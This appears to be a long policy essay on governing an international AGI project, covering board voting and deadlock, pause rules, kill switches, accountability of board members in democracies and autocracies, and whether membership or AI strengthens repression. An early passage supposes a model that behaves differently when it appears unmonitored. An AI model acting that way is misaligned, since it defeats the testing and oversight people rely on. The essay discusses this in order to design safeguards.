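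Either government could also deadlock the board. The index does not measure this risk, because it counts only whose vote makes the difference when something passes. Of the four ways the two governments could vote, only one passes a decision. MacAskill's plan has four blocs, which can vote in sixteen ways. Eight of these pass an ordinary decision, six pass a major one, and only four pass a decision under the founder rule. If the United States and its allies disagreed as often as two rivals with equal vetoes, they would be just as prone to deadlock under the founder rule.

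Deadlock is most dangerous when work continues in the meantime. Suppose testers discover, halfway through a training run, that the model behaves differently when nobody appears to be monitoring it. One government wants to stop and investigate. The other thinks the result is a false alarm and a pause would delay the project by months. If training continues until the board votes to stop it, the second government can keep it running by vetoing the pause. If training needs both governments' continued approval, the first can stop it by withholding its approval. The governments have the same voting rights in both cases, but whether training continues depends on what happens by default when they disagree.

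### Choosing what happens in a deadlock

A default rule settles what happens when a board cannot decide. It affects negotiations long before a deadlock, because a member that likes the default can wait. At Intelsat, the Europeans knew that after 60 days their objections to a budget or a launch might no longer be enough to block it, which gave them a reason to settle earlier.

Intelsat's default made it easier to act, which made sense for an organisation trying to launch satellites on schedule. An AGI project could use a similar rule for buildings and budgets. Using it for training or deployment would be much riskier, because a mistaken deployment might be impossible to reverse, whereas an unnecessary delay wastes time and money. Sixty days could also be far too long. If AI software became 100,000 times more efficient in a year, as in Forethought's fast case, its efficiency would grow more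 than sixfold in that time.

A board with only two members cannot copy Intelsat's solution. Intelsat could lower the number of extra votes the United States needed and still make it find an ally. On a two-member board, lowering the requirement would let one government act alone, which would defeat the purpose of the veto. A neutral third member could break ties, but the two governments would fight over who appointed it, and neither would be likely to let it decide a question of military importance.

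The two governments might accept a narrower arrangement. Before training begins, they could agree on which test results would automatically stop a run and require both governments to approve a restart. Neither would know at that stage which of them the rule would later inconvenience. An independent technical panel could decide whether a result met the agreed threshold, a much smaller power than deciding how to respond. For dangers that nobody had foreseen, either government could order a pause of perhaps two weeks, which would end unless the panel found grounds to extend it.

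A government could abuse a right to pause. If it had a secret laboratory, it could halt the joint project while its own caught up. It could also demand concessions on an unrelated issue before allowing work to resume. A time limit and a panel would reduce this danger, but a government could still do much the same with repeated short pauses unless the treaty limited their number. The pause would also have to cover comparable work outside the joint project, or a government that cheated would benefit from it.

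MacAskill's plan handles a pause differently. The draft treaty does not list stopping a training run as a major decision, so the United States could order or refuse one by itself. The project would have to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tie further development to safety measures. Adopting the policy would require two-thirds of the votes, and it could include automatic pauses. But the draft does not say what happens if members fail to agree on a policy, so the United States could argue that training should go ahead. A better treaty would forbid training above a certain scale until the members had adopted a policy.

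Forethought's plan also includes a safeguard that does not depend on votes. The project's data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access. MacAskill intends these to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI, a particular risk because half of the computing power would be on American soil. He does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, a stronger veto than its votes would give it. If several leaders had to act together, the switches would be harder to misuse but slower to use in an emergency. China would have no access in either case, because it would not be a founder.

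## Whom board members answer to in democracies and autocracies

Individual officials cast their states' votes on a board. An official who defies the government at home might lose a promotion in one country and go to prison in another. Two states with equal votes can therefore differ greatly in how freely their board members act and in how many people at home have a say in those members' decisions.

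Principal-agent theory studies relationships of this kind, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other goals. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the theory to international organisations and defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. Someone who can only remove the agent is therefore not a principal. For example, the US Congress can impeach a president, but this does not make it his principal, because it did not give him his office. If Congress passes a law letting him write environmental rules, it is his principal for that task, because it can later withdraw the power.

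A principal can screen candidates before choosing an agent, monitor the agent's work and punish bad performance. Even then, the agent may shirk, or it may shift policy towards its own preferences, which Hawkins and colleagues call slippage.

### Two chains of delegation

In a parliamentary democracy, citizens elect a legislature, the legislature supports a government, the government appoints a board member, and the board directs the project's managers. In the United States, voters choose the president separately, and Congress controls the president mainly through laws and funding. In an autocracy, the chain of authority starts with the leader or the small group that could remove him.

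| Who delegates to whom | How the principal instructs | What the principal can observe | How the principal can replace or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy: citizens to legislature | Elections and public pressure | News reports, debates, published records | Vote legislators out |
| Democracy: legislature to government | Laws, budgets, conditions on ratifying a treaty | Hearings, audits, closed briefings | Withhold money or, in a parliamentary system, dismiss the government |
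| Democracy: government to board member | Written instructions | Reports and recorded votes | Recall |
| Autocracy: ruling group to leader | Private bargaining | Inside knowledge, which the leader can restrict | Remove him, at great personal risk |
| Autocracy: leader to board member | Orders through the state or party | Reports, party officials, security services | Recall, end of career, detention |
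| Both: board to project managers | Board decisions | Reports, audits, tests of the model | Dismiss managers or change the developer |

The other members benefit from an autocracy's shorter chain of accountability because its legislature is less likely to block funding that its board member has promised. Congress could refuse to pay for a data centre that an American board member had agreed to fund, but China's legislature is unlikely to do this to a Chinese board member.

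A democracy's longer chain of accountability gives more people a chance to stop an abuse. Suppose a president told the American board member to vote for an AI that obeyed him personally. An official could leak the instruction, Congress could hold hearings and cut off funding, and voters could vote against his party. In a personal dictatorship, the same instruction could go from the leader to the board member without reaching anyone able to object.

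Democratic accountability depends on people knowing what their board member does. Much of the project's work would be secret, so citizens could not judge most of their board member's votes, and legislators might hear about them only in closed briefings. This secrecy would remove much of the difference in accountability between democratic and autocratic board members, as would a president who ignored Congress.

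A board member's formal freedom can also overstate their independence. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, the leeway that a principal deliberately grants, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains under the principal's controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little autonomy. A board member might likewise have full discretion to judge whether a model was safe to deploy, but little autonomy because their government pressured them before every vote.

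### The group a leader has to please

A leader can answer to people at home without serving the public. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In a democracy, the winning coalition includes a large share of the voters. In an autocracy, it may be a few hundred party officials, generals or relatives.

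The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. Suppose a government earns $1 billion a year from the project. Split evenly, that would give each member of a 1,000-person coalition $1 million, enough to buy a good deal of loyalty. It would give each of 20 million voters only $50, so the leader would probably do better to spend the money on hospitals or cheaper energy, which everyone can use.

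The size of the selectorate also affects how easily supporters can desert a leader. A challenger who takes power may replace the people who backed him. In a simple version of the theory, he picks a new coalition of the same size at random. If the selectorate has a million members, each of the 1,000 current supporters has a 0.1% chance of keeping a place worth $1 million, so deserting has an expected value of $1,000. With a selectorate of 5,000, the chance is 20% and the expected value is $200,000. The leader with the larger selectorate can therefore treat his supporters much worse before they turn on him. Rigged mass elections produce something like the larger selectorate, while a junta or a ruling family is closer to the smaller one.

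The other members of an AGI project should therefore ask what a seat would bring to a leader's supporters as well as to the country. Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2024) start from a similar assumption in *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations*. They treat member governments as the principals of international organisations, and expect illiberal leaders to use cooperation to protect their hold on power.

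Leaders of democracies want to keep their jobs too, and few of their voters live abroad. An American board member who did exactly what American voters wanted could still vote to use AGI to dominate other countries. Democratic accountability protects a state's own citizens far better than it protects foreigners, so it cannot replace giving other governments votes on the board.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

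Members also need to know whether a government will keep its commitments. Many political scientists expect democracies to be more reliable, because people at home can stop or punish a leader who breaks a promise. The domestic support a leader loses by breaking a public promise is called an audience cost. Ratification also constrains governments, because legislators must approve a treaty before it binds the country, and courts can sometimes enforce it afterwards. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, which compares Japan and the United States, argues that domestic constraints may hold leaders to an agreement even when nothing abroad forces them to comply, and that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor compliance.

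Elections also replace the people who made the promise. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again after Trump returned to office. Obama had not sought Senate approval for the agreement, which made it easier to leave, but Senate approval does little to prevent withdrawal. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without a Senate vote, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

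Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) note in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* that the United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization, the UN Human Rights Council and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Other democracies, including Britain, Argentina and Brazil, have left major organisations or considered leaving. Part of the explanation the researchers discuss is that populist politicians can win votes by describing international organisations as clubs for the elite, or as schemes that let other countries take advantage of their own. An AGI project in which foreign governments could block American decisions would be an obvious target for such attacks.

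Fairley and colleagues tested the wider link between democracy and membership using records of all formal international organisations from 1816 to 2023. In their strictest model, which is based on changes within each country and adjusts for trends in its region, a rise of 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy was associated with about one extra membership. This is a small difference, since the average state belonged to 68 organisations in 2023.

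They then repeated the analysis for every 11-year period. The link was strong just after the Second World War, when democratising states founded many organisations, and again from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, when they mostly joined existing ones. In most other periods, including the years since 2000, there was no clear link, and for part of the 1870s it was negative. An 11-year period contains fewer changes of regime than the full two centuries, so this method could miss a modest effect. Even so, general features of democracy, such as elections and courts, cannot easily explain why the link appears in some periods and not in others.

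The results on withdrawal are more relevant to reliability. Democratising states left more organisations than others in the early 1900s, but Fairley and colleagues found no consistent relationship between democracy and leaving over the whole period. Exits are rare, which makes any pattern hard to detect, and a government can break the rules while remaining a member. Still, these results are no reason to think that a democracy test would keep members from leaving.

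### Which autocracies make reliable partners

How reliably a government cooperates may depend on its partner's political system as well as its own. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to compare leaders' ability to commit themselves, bear the consequences of failed policies and adjust when circumstances change. The model predicted that two democracies or two autocracies would cooperate more readily than one of each, and data on events between states fitted the prediction. A laboratory shared by the United States and China would be a mixed pairing, the more difficult kind. However, the events date from the Cold War, when many of the mixed pairs were states on opposite sides.

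Autocracies also differ greatly in how much their leaders answer to others at home. Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that leaders face audience costs, or domestic punishment for backing down from a threat, when three conditions hold: domestic groups are willing and able to act together against the leader, those groups disapprove of backing down, and outsiders can see that the leader risks punishment. Senior party figures or generals can meet the first condition without an election. Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling resolve in military disputes than most kinds of autocracy. Personal dictatorships and some monarchies did worse, because the leader could keep other powerful people from organising against him.

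Other studies reach similar conclusions. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, separated autocracies by type and concluded that the constraints behind treaty compliance may not be unique to democracies. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, found that pairs of party-dominated regimes come into conflict about as often as pairs of democracies, although avoiding war is a much lower standard than sharing a laboratory.

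An autocrat may also keep an agreement because it helps him stay in power. Bilateral investment treaties limit a government's freedom to take foreign investors' assets, and Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, found that these treaties help autocrats stay in office more than they help democratic leaders. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, reports that autocracies become less likely to start militarised disputes as they become more central to the network of trade agreements. These incentives last only as long as the benefits do. If a leader decided that taking the model weights would secure his rule better than staying in the project, the same motive would lead him to cheat.

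By Weeks's first condition, China is probably a less reliable partner than it was before Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands, because fewer officials could now punish him for breaking a treaty. China also does badly on the third condition because the party keeps its disputes private, so foreign governments could not tell whether the Politburo would object. They can follow an American president's disputes with Congress much more easily, but they might also see his party approve of his breaking the agreement.

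### How China removed Interpol's president

In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei while he was president of Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate. Meng was also China's vice minister for public security, and had two years left of his four-year term at Interpol. Interpol's constitution (1956), as it stood at the time, required everyone on the executive committee, including the president, to represent the organisation and not their countries.

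On 25 September Meng left Lyon, where Interpol is based, for China. His wife said he sent her a message that day telling her to wait for his call, then a knife emoji, according to The New Arab's *China confirms detention of Interpol chief, announces his resignation*. On 7 October China's National Supervisory Commission announced it was investigating him. The commission shares staff and duties with the Communist Party's discipline body, according to Caixin Global's *Missing Interpol Chief Being Probed in China for Corruption* (2018).

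Interpol received Meng's resignation the same day. Its *Media statement concerning the resignation of Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018) announced that the resignation took effect immediately and that Kim Jong Yang of South Korea, the senior vice-president, would act in his place. The Chinese authorities had passed on the resignation while still concealing where Meng was, according to Human Rights Watch's *Interpol's Curious Unconcern About Its Disappeared Ex-Chief* (2018). In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to 13 and a half years in prison for bribery, Reuters (2020) reported.

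Interpol's secretary general, Jürgen Stock, said the organisation had to accept Meng's resignation once China said he was no longer its delegate (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). Interpol's constitution supported Stock's claim, because the assembly elected the president from among the delegates whom governments appointed, and nobody could stay on the executive committee after ceasing to be a delegate. China could therefore have ended Meng's term by dropping him from its delegation, without arresting him. His fixed term and his duty to represent the organisation did not protect him from this.

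The case does not show that China used Meng to steer Interpol. Stock said the bribery charges had nothing to do with Meng's work there, and Meng was one of many senior officials brought down by the same anti-corruption campaign. But Australian Associated Press' *China jails ex-Interpol chief over graft* reports that the party accused him of refusing to follow its decisions. Whatever those decisions were about, the party expected him to obey, although his international post required independence.

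China also lost the presidency, because it could remove Meng but not choose his successor. On the board of an AGI project, each state would normally fill its own seat, so a government could both remove its board member and choose the replacement.

### Protecting officials from their own governments

A fixed term would stop a government from legally recalling an official who voted the wrong way, as long as the term did not depend on the official remaining a national delegate. Meng's case suggests a further rule, that a resignation takes effect only when the official confirms it in person, outside the home country, to someone the other members trust. The state could lose its votes until then, so a government that detained its own board member would temporarily have no say in the project. But the rule would be little help to officials who had family at home or hoped for a career there, and no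 help if the government had chosen a loyalist.

Few governments would accept even this much independence for the people who cast their votes on deploying AGI or releasing its weights. They might accept it for the technical panel that would judge whether a test result met the agreed threshold for stopping a training run. Alter notes in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* that principal-agent theory predicts states will deliberately make international courts unusually independent. An independent agent can make its principals' promises more credible. The technical panel would be useful to the United States and China for the same reason, as long as neither could dictate its findings. Board members could still openly take instructions from their governments.

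A ban on instructions from governments makes sense for the panel. Interpol's constitution forbids its secretary general and staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and bars member states from influencing them. Such a ban gives officials a reason to refuse and other member states grounds for a complaint. It is hard to enforce because private conversations leave little evidence. It would work better if the project controlled panel members' pay and offered them secure jobs and residence abroad after their terms, though an autocracy might refuse to nominate anyone on those conditions.

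If the project published how each state on the board voted, with a delay for sensitive decisions, citizens and legislators in democracies could hold their governments to account. Publishing how each panel member voted would do harm, because governments could see whom to punish. The panel could publish its reasoning and keep its ballots secret, but secrecy offers limited protection in a small group, because a unanimous decision reveals everyone's vote and a government can order its nominee to report on the discussion.

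If a state has more than one seat, staggering appointments so that seats become vacant at different times prevents a new government from replacing all its appointees at once. Suppose each country had three seats on the panel, with six-year terms and one vacancy every two years. An American president who served four years would fill two of the three. Staggering would protect the panel from a sudden change after an American election, but it would also leave voters with some appointees of a government they had rejected. It would barely limit Xi, who has led China's Communist Party since 2012, because a leader who stays in power for six years fills all three seats. If each government had to submit several candidates and the other members chose among them, neither Xi nor an American president could count on getting the most loyal one.

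## Whether membership strengthens authoritarian governments

A seat on the board could help an authoritarian ruler stay in power even if his government's vote never decided anything. He could present the seat as proof that other governments accept him, and share the project's income among his supporters. The best evidence on such effects comes from regional organisations such as the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six monarchies. Autocracies tend to last longer in organisations whose other members are autocratic, while organisations of democracies seem to help some countries become democratic. An AGI project might include both kinds of state, which makes its effect harder to predict.

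### How organisations help rulers

*Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre, 2025) describes how autocrats use regional organisations to protect one another. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) examined 29 of the most autocratic regional organisations for ten activities or treaty commitments that could help a ruler. Eighteen had more than five.

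Recognition by an organisation can reduce foreign criticism of a government. Joseph Kabila claimed re-election as president of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2011, after a vote that local observers called fraudulent. The United States and the European Union questioned the result, but softened their criticism after five African organisations said in a joint statement that they were satisfied with the election.

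Rulers also use an organisation's approval to gain prestige at home. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) is a security bloc that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states. In 2021 its secretary-general toured the Chinese province of Xinjiang. On Chinese state television, he agreed that accusations of abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were false.

Money and jobs help a ruler keep his allies loyal. In March 2011, while protesters in Bahrain demanded political reform, the GCC promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each over ten years for housing and infrastructure. Debre also cites research on sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers have rewarded politicians, business leaders and officers with diplomatic posts in regional organisations.

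Some organisations share soldiers, police and intelligence. Saudi-led troops entered Bahrain under a GCC command in the same month that the money was promised. In 2010 Kyrgyzstan refused entry to a representative of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group that China calls a terrorist organisation. When he travelled on to Kazakhstan, officials there detained him and told him that no SCO member would let him in.

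An organisation can also stop its members from helping a ruler's opponents. During Zimbabwe's violent election crisis of 2008, Zambia wanted the Southern African Development Community (SADC) to intervene. As Debre recounts, SADC instead blocked the publication of independent election reports and helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in power. It also dismantled its human rights court after the court ruled against him.

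The table compares these benefits with what an AGI project might offer.

| Benefit to the ruler | Among the 29 organisations | Possible equivalent in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition abroad | 20 have sent election observers | A seat beside leading democracies |
| Prestige at home | 27 have made stability a goal, which rulers can cite to justify crackdowns | A share in a historic technology |
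| Money and posts | 19 give grants or loans | Profits, contracts and well-paid jobs |
| Shared security resources | 24 have agreed to police cooperation and 12 have intervened militarily | Access to models, and intelligence exchanged to protect the project |
| Protection from interference | 18 have committed to non-interference | A promise not to use AI against a member's sovereignty |

An AGI project would have no reason to observe elections or help members catch dissidents, so membership would probably strengthen authoritarian governments mainly through recognition, prestige and money. But a promise about sovereignty, like the one in Forethought's plan, would need careful wording. A government that censors its citizens could argue that the project broke the promise by offering them an uncensored model.

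### Whether autocracies last longer in such organisations

Debre tested how these organisations affected 120 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. She collected the membership records of 70 regional organisations, leaving out purely technical ones. For each regime and year, she averaged the other members' scores on Polity, an index of how democratic countries are. If a regime belonged to several organisations, she used the most autocratic one. She calls this measure autocratic density.

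Debre then used survival analysis to estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can include regimes that were still in power in 2010, even though nobody knew how long they would last. She analyzed the 101 cases in which democracy replaced a regime separately from the 111 in which another autocratic regime did.

Regimes in organisations with higher autocratic density were less likely to democratise at any given time. Debre estimated that a regime survived for about 40 years before democratising in an organisation whose density was one standard deviation below average, and for about 70 years in one whose density was one standard deviation above. Debre also says that belonging to a highly autocratic club raises the chances of survival more than sixfold, although the estimated survival time less than doubles.

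The pattern remained after she accounted for economic growth, income from natural resources, the type of autocracy, the end of the Cold War and the presence of a dominant autocratic power in the organisation. It also remained when she replaced Polity with V-Dem's index. Having a court with some authority over human rights or good governance made no clear difference, but she recorded only whether an organisation had such a court, not how strong it was.

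Autocratic density did not protect regimes from coups or other takeovers by autocratic rivals. Debre argues that pro-democracy protests can spread to neighbouring countries, so every autocrat in the region has a reason to help stop them. A coup that leaves the system intact threatens the neighbours much less. SADC protected Mugabe from the opposition in 2008 but did not intervene in 2017, when the army removed him and a senior figure from his own party took over.

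The members' wealth made no significant difference either. In *Dictators' clubs*, a summary of her later book, Debre calls support for a regime's legitimacy the most common and important kind of help. The statistical result is only weak evidence that money is unimportant, because she measured how rich the members were, not how much they gave. A rich organisation might give a threatened ruler nothing, while a poorer one might pass on foreign aid.

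### Whether the organisations are the cause

These results have a selection problem. Rulers determined to resist democracy may be more likely to join autocratic organisations, and they might have lasted just as long without them. Geography creates a similar problem, because countries in the same region often share a history, an economic structure and a powerful neighbour.

Debre dealt with part of this. She accounted for recent democratic transitions nearby and, in a further check, for the share of autocracies in the region. The link with autocratic density weakened slightly but remained statistically significant. She also checked for other differences between regions. None of this shows what a regime would have done outside the organisation, and she did not model the decision to join.

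Cottiero and Haggard first estimated how likely each government was to belong to more autocratic organisations, then included a correction based on that estimate when they analysed changes in democracy. They also compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of any national characteristic that stays constant. The correction depends on how well they modelled who joins, so a ruler's private plans could still distort the results.

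Their sample covered autocracies from 1951 to 2010, and they measured the average level of autocracy among a country's fellow members across all its regional organisations. A rise of one standard deviation in that average was associated with a fall in electoral democracy, scored from 0 to 10, of 0.07 points after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five. The five-year fall is about 3% of the scale, so joining a more autocratic set of organisations would not by itself turn a mild autocracy into a harsh one.

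Two of their checks make the finding more credible. If membership protects autocrats by connecting them to other autocrats, the least autocratic organisation a country belongs to should not make it more repressive, and they found that it did not. They also found no link between having autocratic fellow members and later democratic decline in established democracies, which is mildly reassuring for the democracies in a joint project.

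Autocracies that shared more organisations with Russia became less democratic over the next five years, but those that shared more with China became more democratic. Cottiero and Haggard included these counts to rule out other explanations, not to measure China's influence, so the second result may have nothing to do with China. Including them does show that the general finding does not depend simply on sharing organisations with Russia and China.

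*Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown* (Heiss, 2025) uses Cottiero and Haggard's measure to study civil society, the associations and campaign groups that citizens run outside government. In autocracies from 1950 to 2010, belonging to more autocratic organisations was associated with worse conditions for civil society, free expression and civil liberties the following year. The paper uses much of the same data as Cottiero and Haggard, so it does not independently confirm their findings. It is also an unfinished draft that does not yet explain how it would separate the effect of membership from differences in which governments join.

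Heiss's case study shows how an organisation can weaken a promise of reform. In 2016 the International Federation of Journalists and a regional partner secured a declaration on media freedom in the Arab world. Twenty-eight free-expression groups had objected that the Arab League and its member governments would control enforcement. Nobody has used the enforcement procedure since. Press freedom stagnated or fell in every signatory except Sudan, much as it did in countries that had not signed. An AGI project whose members judged one another's human rights records could end up with promises that are similarly unenforced.

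Debre's later book, *The Dictators' Club* (2025), extends the data to 119 regimes and 72 organisations from 1945 to 2020. Tony Sutton, a CIA analyst, reviewed it in December 2025 for Studies in Intelligence, the agency's journal. He considered the statistical pattern well established but the explanations for it only exploratory. In many of the case studies, he wrote, a single friendly country might have provided the same help without any organisation. In Bahrain, for example, Saudi Arabia had both the troops and the money. Debre argues, however, that the GCC gave the Saudi intervention a legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked.

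Together, the studies make it likely that autocratic organisations help autocratic regimes survive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. I would not use Debre's 30 years to predict how much longer the Chinese Communist Party would rule if it joined an AGI project.

### Whether membership improves a government's reputation

Experiments can test reputation more directly, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. The closest experiments concern reforms rather than membership. Calvert Jones ran three of them with American respondents, according to the University of Maryland's *GVPT Associate Professor Calvert W. Jones Publishes Study on Authoritarian Reforms*. In the first, 3,378 people read about an imaginary Middle Eastern country without democracy or a free press. Those told that no reforms were under way rated it about 35 out of 100. Those who read about a reform, such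 as better education or more rights for women, rated it almost ten points higher.

In the third experiment, some of the imaginary governments had promised to fight climate change, reduce global poverty or advance science and technology for the world. These promises are the nearest equivalent to joining an AGI project. Together they raised an index of goodwill and support for trade by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for domestic political reforms. They also reduced support for boycotts and for cutting diplomatic ties by 0.20 points. When respondents read that observers doubted the government's sincerity, the gains were smaller but did not disappear.

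Most of these countries were imaginary, and respondents judged them from a short description. But Jones found a similar pattern for Saudi Arabia, about which many Americans already had opinions. *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies* tested professionals in development and democracy promotion, who might be harder to impress, and found that they too thought better of autocracies that strengthened women's rights.

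Signing an international agreement may earn less praise than a reform at home. Jones cites a study by Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons, who examined official statements by the European Union, the US State Department and Amnesty International and found little evidence that governments win praise for ratifying human rights treaties. Joining an AGI project would be a much bigger event than most ratifications, so it would attract more attention, but also more criticism.

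A better image abroad does not necessarily make a ruler more popular at home. *Fostering Support for Non-Democratic Rule* compared surveys from 31 non-democracies and found that more political liberalisation did not clearly increase support for the regime. Part-ownership of AGI might do more to increase support, because state media could present it as a national triumph without the government having to give citizens any new freedoms.

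Authoritarian members could also damage the project's legitimacy, though there is some evidence against this. *Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance* (Bae, 2026) reports experiments in the Philippines and Australia in which people still regarded international law as legitimate when only authoritarian states endorsed it. An AGI project could be different, since people might fear what an authoritarian member would do with the technology even if they did not object to its endorsing a legal rule.

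### When membership helps democracy

Membership of an international organisation can also help a state become more democratic. Pevehouse (2002), in *Democracy from the Outside-In*, found that membership of regional organisations was associated with transitions to democracy between 1950 and 1992. In a later book, Pevehouse argues that these organisations change how much groups that could block democracy, such as business elites and the military, stand to gain or lose from it. For example, business owners who expect an elected government to seize their property may fear democracy less if a treaty protects them. The book follows this process in six countries, including Hungary, Greece and Paraguay.

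Selection also makes it hard to tell whether membership promotes democracy. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that leaders of democratising countries join organisations because they find it hard to convince others that their reforms will last. Some of these countries would probably have become democratic anyway. Membership may still have made the change harder to reverse, but this effect depends on a government having already begun to reform. China's government has not begun a democratic transition, and nothing in this research suggests that a board seat would start one.

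Debre similarly concludes that both kinds of organisation reinforce the direction in which a country is already moving. Organisations themselves rarely change direction, but the Organization of American States, which began with many military dictatorships among its members, later developed one of the world's strongest regional human rights systems.

Even organisations with liberal aims can harm democracy in their member states. Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* links democratic backsliding to governments' delegation of policy to international bodies. An AGI project could have this effect on its democratic members, because their governments would make important decisions on a secret board instead of in their legislatures.

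### How far the evidence applies to an AGI project

Both major datasets on autocratic organisations exclude purely technical bodies, on the grounds that a body regulating a single industry has little to do with a ruler's survival. An AGI project would do technical work, but it would be politically important and its members would come from several regions. It would therefore fall outside the cases studied by Debre and by Cottiero and Haggard, whatever its membership.

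Their results suggest that the mix of members matters more than membership itself. If China joined Forethought's nine democratic founders, every other voting member might be a democracy. China would still belong to the SCO, so its score would not change on Debre's measure, which counts only a country's most autocratic organisation. Cottiero and Haggard's measure averages across organisations, so China's fellow members would be slightly more democratic on average. Neither measure gives reason to expect such a project to strengthen the party as an autocratic bloc might.

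Bae points out, however, that an organisation split between democracies and autocracies can have the same average score as one full of countries in between, although the split organisation may behave very differently. The averages would make little sense for a joint laboratory whose only members were the United States and China. China would appear to belong to a democratic organisation and the United States to an autocratic one, because each country's average would simply be its partner's score.

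SADC had democratic members, including South Africa and Botswana, but it worked by consensus, so its autocracies could water down criticism of Zimbabwe. South Africa also helped to protect Mugabe, partly because of old ties between the liberation movements that governed the two countries. A democratic majority on an AGI board would therefore not be enough to punish a member if doing so required everyone's consent, or if some democracies had their own reasons to protect that member.

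Dependence could give democracies a reason to protect an authoritarian member. If a joint laboratory needed China's approval for each training run, an American president might avoid sanctions over Xinjiang for fear of delaying the project. Debre gives the example of the EU's dependence on Russian energy, which helped to fund a hostile government. This protection could exist even if no other member were autocratic, so measures of autocratic density would not capture it. It could be worth more to China than recognition, since China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

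A smaller autocracy might gain more from the money. The GCC promised Bahrain about $1 billion a year. Under Forethought's plan, if every country were in good standing, Bahrain would receive about 0.027% of the project's profits, which would have to reach nearly $4 trillion a year to match the GCC's promise. Buying shares would bring in much more than good standing, since a 1% stake would pay $1 billion a year once profits reached $100 billion. The income from a project that automated much of the economy could therefore far exceed anything in the historical data.

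Large AGI profits might work more like oil revenue than ordinary aid, because a ruler could spend them without taxing his citizens. Debre found no significant link between resource income and democratisation, but earlier research she cites suggests that oil wealth protects regimes from coups by paying for larger security forces. An AGI project could therefore protect regimes in a way that regional organisations do not. If a ruler could also use the project's models to replace some of the officials and soldiers he depends on, he would have even less to fear from them.

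## Keeping project AI out of domestic repression

An authoritarian member could also turn the project's models on its own citizens. Repression takes a lot of labour, because people have to watch the cameras, read the messages, delete the posts, work out who organised a protest and break it up. AI can already do some of this work. A government with AGI would need far fewer helpers and could repress many more people.

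The number of helpers matters because helpers can refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him and the crackdown went ahead. But a ruler who needs tens of thousands of soldiers has to wonder how many others will refuse, and officials can obstruct him more quietly by losing a file or warning a neighbour. If machines did these jobs, he could stop worrying about disobedience, unless their developers had trained them to refuse.

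### What AI already does for repressive governments

The best measurement of AI's effect on unrest concerns facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI there rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

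Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They predicted how much unrest local weather would produce when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then compared prefectures that had bought a lot of AI with those that had bought little. Protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger. For AI and surveillance cameras together, the reduction was about half.

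The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in the simplest version it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It is more credible because AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run prefectures buying more technology and having fewer protests. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs, so even this fairly crude technology seems to have replaced some officers on the street.

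Governments can use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd, and language models to process what people write and say. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found Chinese agencies using language models at every stage of criminal justice. A county police force in Gansu announced that its platform, which includes the Chinese model DeepSeek, could analyse suspects' movements. The prison administration in Fujian said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments into profiles that predict their behaviour. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had deployed a language model from the company iFlyTek.

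Much of this evidence comes from announcements by agencies and companies, which have reasons to exaggerate. Ryan and colleagues themselves judge that the use of generative AI in city surveillance is still at an early stage. Automated censorship systems can delete banned material within seconds, but more than 100 job advertisements for censors show that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement.

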